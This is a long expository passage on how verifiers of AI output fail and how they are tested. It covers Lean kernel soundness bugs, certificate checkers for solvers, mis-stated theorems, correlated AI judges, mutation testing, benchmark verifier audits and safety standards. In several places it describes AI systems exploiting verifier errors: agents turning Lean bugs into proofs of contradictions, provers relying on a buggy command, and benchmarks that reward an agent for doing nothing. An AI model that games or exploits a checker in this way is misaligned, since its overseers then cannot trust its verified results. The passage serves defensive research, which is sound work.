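The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which optimises the program and which the proof covered. They found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers. They had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and had designed Csmith to look for bugs in this part. This is strong evidence that the proof prevented real errors, but only for the features Csmith could generate, which did not include floating-point numbers or text strings. It does not settle Jones's question, because nobody compared the cost of the proof with the cost of equally thorough testing.

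### Bugs in the proof checker

Proof assistants such as Lean limit the damage from their own bugs by separating the tools that help construct a proof from the small kernel that checks it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration that used Lean, calls the kernel the smallest and most trusted part. A soundness bug is an error that makes the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. With one such proof, a user can prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

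Lean's developers recently had to repair several soundness bugs. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), version 4.32.1 fixed one in the kernel that an OpenAI model had helped to find. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI found by having AI systems attack Lean. An OpenAI agent turned one of these three into two proofs of a contradiction. A mathematician is unlikely to depend on such a bug by accident, but a model trained on Lean's verdicts could learn to use one.

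A second, independently written kernel provides some protection, because a false proof then has to exploit a bug in both. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* also suggests proving the kernel correct, or keeping it small enough for people to check.

Even a perfect kernel depends on the logic it implements. For safety claims, that logic only needs to be free of contradictions. Suppose a program is proved never to violate a rule on any input, but one input does make it violate the rule. Calculating what the program does with that input would give a proof of the violation in the same logic. Both the claim and its opposite would then be provable, so the logic would contain a contradiction.

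Other errors occurred because software around Lean bypassed the kernel. *NanoProof* (2026) describes one in the Lean REPL, a program that lets other software send Lean a proof step by step. The REPL did not use the kernel to check some of these steps, so it accepted some incorrect proofs. An update made it check the whole proof after each step. It then stopped accepting incorrect proofs, but wrongly rejected some proofs that split into branches.

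*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a similar bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0. The command `apply?` could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Another command, `native_decide`, lets Lean's compiler calculate an answer without the kernel repeating the calculation, and bugs in the compiler have led to proofs of contradictions. The Lean community now provides a separate checker that forbids such shortcuts.

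### Verified checkers for untrusted solvers

Many program verifiers rely on a solver, a large program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, uses a solver called z3. It queries z3 for inputs that would make a program violate its specification, and accepts the program if every query returns "unsatisfiable". Anyone can check an input that z3 finds, but an "unsatisfiable" result gives people nothing to inspect, and researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in z3.

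The solver can supply a witness, as a certifying algorithm does. Suppose x and y are each true or false, and the solver claims that these four conditions cannot all hold:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x is false, condition 1 makes y true and condition 2 makes y false, so x must be true. But then condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 makes y false, so the conditions can't all hold. A certificate lists these steps and the conditions each one uses, so a checker only has to follow the steps, without searching.

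In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build checkers for several kinds of certificate. A human chose what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the code or the proofs. For most kinds, separate agents built two checkers. The first was generated from a proved description in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The second was a faster Rust program verified with Verus.

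The checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus needed from z3 for 20 software packages. Three of these packages were the Rust checkers, so their verification no longer depended on trusting z3. Philipp or an agent had written the other 17 as examples, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform on other people's code.

With two checkers, errors that would have gone unnoticed showed up as disagreements. In one comparison, the two checkers for one format gave the same verdict on all 14,555 cases but differed in six ways in how they read input files. Comparisons with other people's tools showed that five solvers gave wrong answers and three proof checkers accepted proofs they should have rejected. One of those checkers accepted a final step that had no justification. Another read −010 as −8, because some programming languages treat a number with a leading zero as base eight.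 The maintainers of two solvers, z3 and clasp, soon fixed most of the bugs Philipp reported to them, which supports these findings.

A solver called Sundance made a different mistake. It ignored a command to withdraw the condition x = 1, then proved that x could not equal both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid, even though Sundance had been given a different problem.

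Philipp's own system had errors too. Its agents wrote a formal description of the language into which Verus translates programs, and other AI agents reviewed the description six times. Four of the reviews found defects, although the system's validator had reported complete success each time. In the fourth round, the reviewer devised a name that two trusted parsers split differently, and the system certified a false result. In another test, a checker with two exit commands swapped still passed verification, although it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The correctness proof had covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed, and Philipp later extended the proof.

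The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, while a human has to review about 5,000 lines of specifications. But the trusted base also includes Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, some parsers that no human has read, and the front end that translates Rust for Verus. Philipp knows of three bugs in that front end that let Verus accept a false claim. Certifying z3's answers does not catch these bugs, because z3 answers the mistranslated query correctly.

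Another risk is common-cause failure, because almost all the agents ran the same model and a reviewer may miss the same things as the author. Philipp acknowledges this risk for the specifications, parsers and reviews, but considers it less serious for the proofs, because different kernels and solvers check them. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, but different teams had designed those compilers, so this is weak evidence that programs written by one model would fail independently. Philipp's account of the reviews covers only one project, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

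### What a small kernel cannot check

A false proof is unlikely to pass the kernel, a small program that many people have examined, and supporters of formal proof often cite this in response to concerns about bugs. But the kernel only checks the proof of a formal statement. People still have to ensure that the statement means what was intended and that its premises are true. If the dose table lists a limit of 20 where it should list 10, a proof that no dose exceeds the table's limit can be correct and still allow doses up to twice the intended limit.

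Mis-stated theorems can look right. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never gives a negative result, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose the hospital's programmers want to rule out overdoses and specify that the limit minus the dose must never be negative. With natural numbers, this holds for every dose, even a dose of 350 when the limit is 200, because the difference is 0. The kernel correctly accepts a proof of this specification, but the proof doesn't rule out overdoses.

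Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in five collections of theorems that developers use to test AI provers. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, including 398 with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. In some cases a counterexample refuted the theorem, and in others the theorem was vacuous, meaning that its conditions contradicted one another, so any conclusion followed.

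Neither number is an error rate. The researchers counted 13 versions of the five collections separately, so the same mistake can appear several times. Half of the 398 proven findings were assumed axioms in a single collection. Most of the other 4,435 findings were warnings, many of which may be harmless, such as a division where the divisor is not guaranteed to be nonzero. The full version of FormalMath, the largest collection, had 141 proven findings in 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 per hundred. The true share of faulty problems could be higher, because these checks cannot detect a valid theorem that states something other than the intended problem.

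A formal statement that is too weak causes false acceptances. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how the AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only in a formal version that was easier than he had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

The verifier rejects every attempt to prove a false statement. The researchers selected 20 problems with faulty statements that were impossible to prove, and two AI provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

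*Maestro* (2026), a paper on another AI prover, reports that the prover disproved 22 statements in five collections. One was meant to be about f(1/2), for a function f, but its author had written `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. Eleven of the 22 came from a collection about the correctness of programs, so the problem extends beyond pure mathematics.

Using AI to translate answers into formal statements adds to the risk. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers this way and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. The proof step cannot detect a mistranslation, so better proof checking alone is unlikely to remove these errors.

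Repeated failures to prove a false statement give some warning that it is wrong. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistical learning theory, the AI missed the errors in three mis-stated theorems through several rounds of review and kept restructuring its proofs until a human found counterexamples. A statement that is too weak gives no such warning, because its proof succeeds.

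In *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), mathematicians had an AI agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they thought possible, because a proof could have exposed a fault in their definitions or assumptions. They also checked the main statements by hand.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could do this reading. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 detected 91 per cent of the mismatches between the formal and informal versions, but about three quarters of its warnings were wrong. The model could reduce how much people had to read, but a person still had to decide whether each flagged theorem meant what its author intended.

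## Trials: which methods find or reduce a verifier's errors

Researchers have tested several ways of catching a verifier's mistakes before anyone relies on its verdicts. One of the oldest is to have several people write the same program separately and take a majority vote of the programs' outputs, which helps to the extent that the versions contain different mistakes.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

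In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program computed from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

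Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of them.

Several programmers had made the same mistakes. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and each shared fault in the first analysis occurred at both universities. The 200 entry tests were unlikely to find such rare faults. One fault caused 607 failures in the million runs, so it had an 89 per cent chance of going undetected in 200 random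 tests.

Voting still reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17, to an average of 0.004 per cent for groups of three programs. If failures had been independent, the rate would have fallen by a factor of more than 600. The actual reduction is close to the factor of 20 for three sensors with a 5 per cent common-cause share.

### The dispute over independent versions

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis and his former students. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had worked too casually and that 200 entry tests were too few. They also cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which they set stricter rules and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

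In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also point out that the critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs developed by a method closely related to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent.

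Knight and Leveson's reply makes a convincing case that engineers can't assume program versions fail independently. It doesn't show that voting is useless, and they never claimed it did. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still describe the correlation of faults as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

If two verifiers that only accept or reject are both wrong about an input, their verdicts agree, because each can be wrong in only one way. One critic's objection to Knight and Leveson therefore has little force for verifiers. The critic said they counted every case in which most versions failed, while a voting system gives a wrong output only if most versions make the same error.

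Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, because they would need too many tests, as was the case for three sensors.

### Nine AI judges with about two votes

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Developers also use panels of models as judges, and there it also matters whether the members make different mistakes.

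Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common choice of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The measured value was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes.

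The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. Nine judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Adding judges would hardly help, because at this correlation the formula never gives more than the equivalent of 2.6 independent votes. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

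Kohli deliberately included pairs that people disagreed on, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. A developer also doesn't know in advance which judge will be best. But when the task was instead to compare the quality of two answers, the panel was still worth only 2.0 votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other judges, which together were worth 3.51 independent votes. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Using different models therefore helps, but they still share many errors. A hospital that asks ten models to approve a dose should count a unanimous verdict as three or four independent opinions at most.

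### Coverage and mutation testing

A team with only one version of its verifier can measure how thoroughly it has tested that version. Suppose the hospital's dose checker is this function:

```python
def accept(dose, weight, per_kg, poor_kidneys):
    limit = weight * per_kg
    if poor_kidneys:
        limit = limit / 2
    if dose > limit:
        return False
    return True
```

The programmers test the function using the case of a child who weighs 20 kilograms and has poor kidney function. The table gives 10 milligrams per kilogram, and the limit for this child is 100 milligrams. They check that the function rejects 150 milligrams and accepts 90. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. These two tests run every statement, so coverage is 100 per cent.

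Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects mistakes in a program. A tool creates many altered versions of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on each. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

| Original | Mutant | Do the two tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| `weight * per_kg` | `weight + per_kg` | Yes, because it rejects 90 |
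| `limit / 2` | `limit * 2` | Yes, because it accepts 150 |
| `if poor_kidneys` | `if True` | No |
| `dose > limit` | `dose >= limit` | No |

The mutation score is 50 per cent despite full coverage. Each surviving mutant points to a missing test. A dose of 180 for a child with healthy kidneys would catch the third mutant, and a dose of exactly 100 for the child with poor kidney function would catch the fourth. Some mutants can't fail any test because they behave exactly like the original program, such as one that multiplies the limit by 0.5 instead of dividing it by 2. Someone has to leave these mutants out of the score.

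Neither measure reveals a rule that the programmers forgot. For example, the function might omit the rule that no patient may receive more than 1,000 milligrams, whatever their weight. It would then have no line for that rule that a test could run or a tool could change.

### Property-based testing and fuzzing

In property-based testing, programmers state a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. For example, they could state that the function never accepts a dose above 1,000 milligrams. If the tool generates a dose of 1,100 milligrams for a 120-kilogram patient with healthy kidneys, the function accepts it, and the tool reports a counterexample. The tool can find this error without anyone thinking to test a heavy patient, but the programmers must know the rule.

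Fuzzing feeds a program strange or malformed inputs, usually to find crashes. One such input is NaN ("not a number"), a value computers use for undefined results. In Python, checking whether any number is greater than NaN returns false. If the scale sends NaN as the weight, the limit is also NaN, `dose > limit` is false, and the function accepts every dose. The program doesn't crash, so the fuzzer needs a rule to recognise the error, such as never accepting a dose without a positive weight. The programmers could fix the error by accepting a dose only if `dose <= limit`, which is also false for NaN.

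### Do the scores predict which faults tests will catch?

Large test suites tend to have high coverage and to catch many faults, so coverage can correlate with catching faults even if it adds little information beyond suite size. When Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) controlled for suite size, the correlation was no longer strong. Just and colleagues (2014) found that suites that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, cite both studies and consider mutation testing a stronger criterion than coverage.

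Sion and April's own experiment shows the method's limits. Working from specifications, an AI model wrote three small services, including one for booking rooms, and tests for them. The same model then wrote more tests in a fresh conversation, without access to the first. Sion and April planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services and counted how many each set of tests caught.

| Who wrote the tests | Mutation score | Planted faults caught |
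|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the program | 95.2% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh conversation, from the specification | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh conversation, from the specification and the code | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh conversation, from the specification first and the code later | 99.3% | 95.4% |
| Another developer's model, from the specification first and the code later | 96.6% | 85.1% |

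The other developer's tests had a slightly higher mutation score than those in the third row, but the share of planted faults they caught was 8.6 percentage points lower. Five sets of tests are too few to show how often this happens. But when every score is above 95 per cent, small differences between them seem to be a poor guide to which tests are better.

The fresh conversation helped mainly with subtle interactions that the model had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, a service should recognise a repeated payment request from the same user even after a new login. The model's own tests never caught a planted fault in this rule or a similar one, while the two-stage tests caught them in six of ten cases. On most faults the two sets of tests did equally well. Using another developer's model didn't help, but Sion and April compared only one pair, so that model may have been a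 weaker tester.

### Tests that demand the wrong result

Extra tests can cause false rejections. Sion and April call a test a false oracle if a correct reference program fails it, and they found that 0.7 to 2.3 per cent of the verifying models' tests were of this kind. Even at the lower rate, a suite of 100 tests would have a 50 per cent chance of containing at least one false oracle. A hospital that requires a program to pass every test in such a suite would then reject a correct program about half the time.

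In the experiment, the two-stage tests blocked eight of 15 correct programs under this rule. The other developer's tests had the highest rate of false oracles but blocked none. This is possible because a test can fail on the reference program and still pass on a different program.

Sion and April had first counted 14 blocked programs instead of eight because a bug made the test software call every test without arguments. Tests that needed arguments therefore failed on any program. This explained 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had classed as invalid. The model that had written the programs exposed the bug when it rejected some of these failures and gave the reason. All 15 programs were correct, so the experiment couldn't show how often the tests would stop a faulty one.

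Gupta and Joshi cite a worse result, in which 61.9 per cent of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference patch. Running new tests on a program already accepted as correct would expose such defects with little effort, but it wouldn't expose tests that are too specific to that program, a problem Yu and colleagues also found in their SWE-bench audit.

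### The five gates of Veritas

A team can check a verifier in the same way, by giving it solutions that it already knows to be right or wrong. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, organise such trials into five gates. In the hospital they might look like this:

| Gate | Requirement | Example for a 20-kilogram child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The verifier accepts a known correct solution | 180 mg passes |
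| 2 | It accepts some solutions and rejects others | 180 mg passes and 350 mg fails |
| 3 | If someone deletes one of its checks, a trial solution exposes the deletion | Without the kidney rule, 150 mg passes for a child with poor kidney function |
| 4 | A person examines every unexpected verdict | A pharmacist decides whether the trial dose or the checker is wrong |
| 5 | Three runs give the same verdicts | 180 mg passes every time |

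Gate 3 applies the idea of mutation testing to the verifier, and a failure at this gate means the trial solutions are too few or too easy. Zhang, Bai and their co-authors ran all five gates on SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They ran only gates 1, 2 and 4 on two other benchmarks of command-line and scientific tasks.

The trials exposed many false acceptances in the benchmarks' official verifiers. In τ²-bench, the verifiers for 89 of 146 tasks made no mistakes on the trial solutions. On another 33 tasks, the verifiers rejected an agent that did nothing, but they accepted at least one near miss, such as a solution with one step left out. They caught an average of 53 per cent of the near misses on these tasks. On 23 tasks, an agent could get full marks by doing nothing.

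Other benchmarks had similar problems. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the researchers removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks. In MCP-Atlas, the AI judge that marks the answers changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks, which is the kind of error Gate 5 is meant to catch. Zhang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier can pass all the gates and still be wrong about a solution unlike those in the trial.

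### Verifiers written by a model

Veritas itself is a system in which an AI model writes new verifiers. The model sees the task but no solutions. The researchers measured how well its verifiers agreed with the official verdicts that had survived the gates, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. If the official verifier and the new one each accept half of the solutions, 89 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The researchers counted a missing verdict as an error.

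| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science (scientific tasks) | 0.55 | 0.47 |

All the systems in this comparison used the same underlying model. Veritas came first each time, but its lead was never more than 0.08. Two runs of one ordinary agent with the same setup on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, and the researchers ran most configurations only once, so the ranking is uncertain. With one other underlying model, an ordinary agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the two could be compared.

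On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas verifiers were more likely to reject a correct solution than to accept a damaged one. They accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions, and a few missing verdicts explain little of the shortfall. They rejected 89 per cent of the deliberately damaged solutions that the official tests had also rejected. Youden's index, the sum of these two rates minus one, is therefore about 0.34 on these examples. A dose checker with these rates would reject more than half of the correct doses.

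Veritas tells the model which evidence the verifier will have and instructs it to prefer records of what happened over the agent's account. In one banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity. One run had no verification on record, but a verifier from an ordinary agent accepted it because the customer had mentioned a date of birth in the conversation. The Veritas verifier checked the database and rejected the run.

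### Injecting false sensor readings

All these trials assume that the verifier receives true inputs. Engineers can test how it responds to a faulty sensor by feeding it false readings, a method called fault injection.

Suppose the dose checker does not calculate a limit if the scale's reading differs by more than 20 per cent from the child's last recorded weight. To find how large an error can go unnoticed, the hospital can replay old weighings with added errors of various sizes. If a child's recorded and actual weights are both 20 kilograms, the checker rejects a reading of 40, but it accepts a reading of 24 and raises the limit from 200 to 240 milligrams. Replaying the same weighings without added errors shows how often the checker wrongly rejects a reading, mostly because a child has gained more than 20 per cent since the last weighing.

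A Veritas verifier used a related method to test a program meant to locate damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. It took recordings from a healthy plate and added an echo to every signal that passed near a chosen point, so a correct program would locate damage there. It rejected a placeholder that always reported the centre of the plate. A simpler verifier, which used only the healthy recordings, accepted the placeholder because it counted any point on the plate as a valid answer.

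Fault injection covers only the kinds of fault that engineers think of. Airbus's tests of the A330 never included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Testers would not have needed to guess that interval if they had injected pairs of spikes at random intervals. For example, if each spike lasts a tenth of a second and the second starts at a random time within ten seconds of the first, the second spike will be present at the critical moment in about one pair in a hundred. With 500 pairs, the chance of this happening at least once is 99 per cent.

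There is less evidence about how well fault injection works in practice than about how well software tests do. One example is the drone whose safety filter coped with an attack on one of its two sensor units.

### Measuring the verifiers of robots

A robot's verifier must often judge from camera images whether the robot has completed its task. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers of robot behaviour and examines how their developers validated them. The simplest measure is how often the verifier agrees with human judges on a fixed set of recordings.

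A single agreement rate doesn't show whether a verifier's errors are false acceptances or false rejections. If 90 of 100 recordings show a success, a verifier that accepts everything agrees with the human judges 90 per cent of the time. Wan and colleagues therefore want developers to report the two kinds of error separately. The rate is also uncertain when the sample is small. If a verifier is right on 95 of 100 recordings, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 89 to 98 per cent.

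Some developers save time by judging robots on AI-generated video, which can also affect a verifier's accuracy. One verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between generated and real video of the same tasks, and its developers attributed the difference to flaws in the generated video. Wan and colleagues audited 13 evaluation resources and found that two relied on generated video without measuring the verifier's errors on it.

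A verifier's error rate can rise during training, so Wan and colleagues propose scoring the robot before and after training, using both the training verifier and a panel of other verifiers. If the robot's score rises by 20 points on the training verifier and five on the panel, the ratio of the panel's gain to the training verifier's is 0.25, so three quarters of the apparent gain may come from exploiting the training verifier's errors. Kohli's result suggests caution, because a panel with the same weaknesses as the training verifier would also show a false gain.

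They also recommend searching for behaviour that the verifier wrongly accepts. None of the agreement rates in their survey came from such a search.

### What each method can detect

| Method | Faulty sensor | Wrong reference data | Test-suite gap | Cost in false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting among versions | Only if they use different sensors | Only if they use different sources | Yes, unless most versions share the mistake | Higher if every version must accept |
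| Mutation testing | No | No | Yes, but not for a missing rule | None, unless the added tests are wrong or too specific |
| Property-based testing | No | Only if an entry breaks a stated rule | Yes, if someone knows the rule | Rises if the rule is too strict |
| Fuzzing | Only a failure to handle malformed readings | Only a failure to handle malformed files | Yes, for unusual inputs | Low, if the program refuses only invalid inputs |
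| Known right and wrong solutions | No | Yes, if the entry affects one of them | Yes, for the cases included | None, and gate 1 reveals existing ones |
| Fault injection | Shows which false readings the verifier would catch | Shows which altered entries it would catch | Only in how it handles faults | Depends on how sensitive the alarm is |

Most of the measured results concern test-suite gaps. Gupta and Joshi found a similar imbalance in their review of RLVR, where researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of verifier error. Trials before deployment also can't detect that a scale will lose its calibration a month later, so the hospital would still have to check it regularly with a known mass.

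## Standards and safety cases: what is demanded of the trusted component

Industries that rely on automatic protection make regular checks of this kind compulsory and call them proof tests. Suppose the hospital's scale develops a hidden fault once in 15 years on average. If staff check it once a year, a fault lasts about six months before they find it, so the scale is wrong about 3 per cent of the time. If they check it every day, a fault lasts about half a day, and the scale is wrong about 0.009 per cent of the time.

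This assumes that the check reveals every fault. If staff always use a 5-kilogram mass, they may miss faults that affect only heavier loads. Suppose one fault in ten is of this type and the hospital replaces the scale after ten years. Even with daily checks, the scale is then wrong about 3 per cent of the time, the same as with a yearly check that catches every fault.

### Failure-rate targets in IEC 61508

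IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, limits how often a safety function may fail. The function includes everything from the sensor to the device that acts, so in the hospital the scale would count as much as the program. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and greater risks call for higher levels. PR electronics, a manufacturer of industrial instruments, gives these ranges in a poster:

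| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The middle column applies to functions that have to act at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. A shutdown sensor with the same fault rate as the scale would be in the SIL 1 range if it were checked perfectly every year, and in the SIL 4 range if it were checked perfectly every day. The last column applies to functions that have to act more often, like the dose checker.

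According to Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, engineers add the failure rates of all the components in the chain, and the sum must stay below the limit. A very reliable program therefore can't compensate for a scale whose failure rate alone exceeds the limit.

These calculations work best for hardware that wears out. For software, IEC 61508 mainly recommends development and testing techniques, and its recommendations are stricter at higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, but states that it is very difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

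### Test coverage and tools in aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires activities such as reviews and tests but sets no failure rate for programs. It requires more of this work when a failure would be more serious. Developers must reach full statement coverage if the worst outcome is "major", decision coverage if it is "hazardous", and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) if it is "catastrophic".

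Suppose the dose checker halves the limit if a patient has poor kidney function or is under one year old. Statement coverage needs only one test, such as an adult with poor kidney function, to run the line that halves the limit. Decision coverage also needs a patient for whom the program does not change the limit, such as an adult with healthy kidneys. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself, so the programmers must add a test with a baby who has healthy kidneys. Of these three tests, only the last would reveal a typo that made the age condition always false. With n conditions, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

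Programmers derive the tests from written requirements and measure coverage afterwards. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. But neither statement coverage nor MC/DC can reveal a rule that everyone forgot.

The standard also depends on correctly judging how serious a failure would be. Boeing, for example, classified the MCAS hazard as only "major". A company that underestimates a hazard can meet every requirement for the lower level and still build an unsafe aircraft.

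A companion standard, DO-330, covers software tools. If a tool replaces a required step and nobody checks its output, it needs qualification, which means documented evidence that it works. For the most critical software, a tool that generates code must meet the strictest of five levels, while a tool that only checks code must meet one of the two most lenient. Generators are held to a stricter level because a faulty one can introduce an error into the aircraft, whereas a faulty checker does harm only when it misses an error that already exists.

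That reasoning suits human programmers who don't know what the checker misses. It is much weaker for an AI model trained on the checker's verdicts, because training can favour errors the checker misses. Developers who apply DO-330 to such a checker should therefore be reluctant to use the lenient levels.

### Data, inadequate sensors and runtime monitors

DO-200B covers navigation databases and other aeronautical data. Companies that process the data must define the accuracy, resolution, completeness, format and timeliness that its users need. They must also be able to trace the data to its source and provide enough assurance that processing has not corrupted it. The hospital could set similar requirements for its dose table, including an expiry date for each entry. However, DO-200B mainly concerns what happens to data between receipt and delivery, so a plausible mistake by the original supplier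 can pass through a compliant company unchanged.

Components can also work as designed and still be inadequate. For example, a working camera may not show a pedestrian when it is dazzled by low sun. ISO 21448, which covers such weaknesses in cars, requires developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Cruise robotaxi's misclassification of a collision appears to be an example of this kind of weakness.

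ASTM F3269 applies runtime assurance, the principle behind the Simplex architecture, to aircraft. The monitor, the switch and the baseline controller need the level of assurance that the hazard requires, while the advanced controller can have less. The architecture also includes an input manager, which must supply the monitor with trustworthy data. The designers of the braking car would therefore have to justify the distance sensor as well as the braking rule.

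### Whether compliance prevents failures

Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that there is little compelling evidence that standards for safety-critical software work. The two NASA researchers organised a workshop in 2014 on how to test whether they do. They accept that aviation software has an excellent safety record, but do not think this shows that the standards are responsible. Careful developers may both follow the standards and write safe software, and nobody has accurately measured how closely compliance correlates with safety. A standard that worked for older aircraft might also work less well for more complex or autonomous systems.

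Workshop participants suggested several ways a standard might help. Its requirements may act as a series of filters, each catching faults that others miss. It may help developers learn good practice, keep incompetent companies out of the market, or give certifiers the power to insist on a safer design. Some participants thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software without any standard. If much of the benefit comes from certifiers, a hospital that copies the required tests but has no assessor who can refuse approval will not get that benefit.

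Graydon and Holloway also distinguish correctness from safety. DO-178C takes the software requirements from a separate safety analysis and aims to show that the program meets them. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that faulty requirements are a bigger problem than faulty programming. The Qantas accident fits this pattern, because two teams had correctly programmed a filter whose specification was flawed.

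The standards are difficult to evaluate by counting accidents because failures are rare. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose testing a theory of certification instead. In this theory, compliance with a standard gives assessors some confidence that a program has no faults, and that confidence supports a cautious prediction about its operation. Justifying the confidence is the hard part, but if the probability that the program has no faults is 99 per cent, for example, the probability that it never fails is at least 99 per cent, however long it runs.

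### What failure-free tests can show

Testing provides more direct evidence of a failure rate. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still consistent with n successes at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a dose checker rejects 3,000 overdoses without a mistake, its false acceptance rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. One mistake raises that bound to about 0.16 per cent. If the programmers then correct the fault, the earlier trials no longer give a simple bound, because the program has changed.

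The overdoses in the trials must also resemble those the AI model will propose, and someone has to recognise every wrong verdict. A bound measured on one model's proposals may not hold for the next model, or for the same model after more training.

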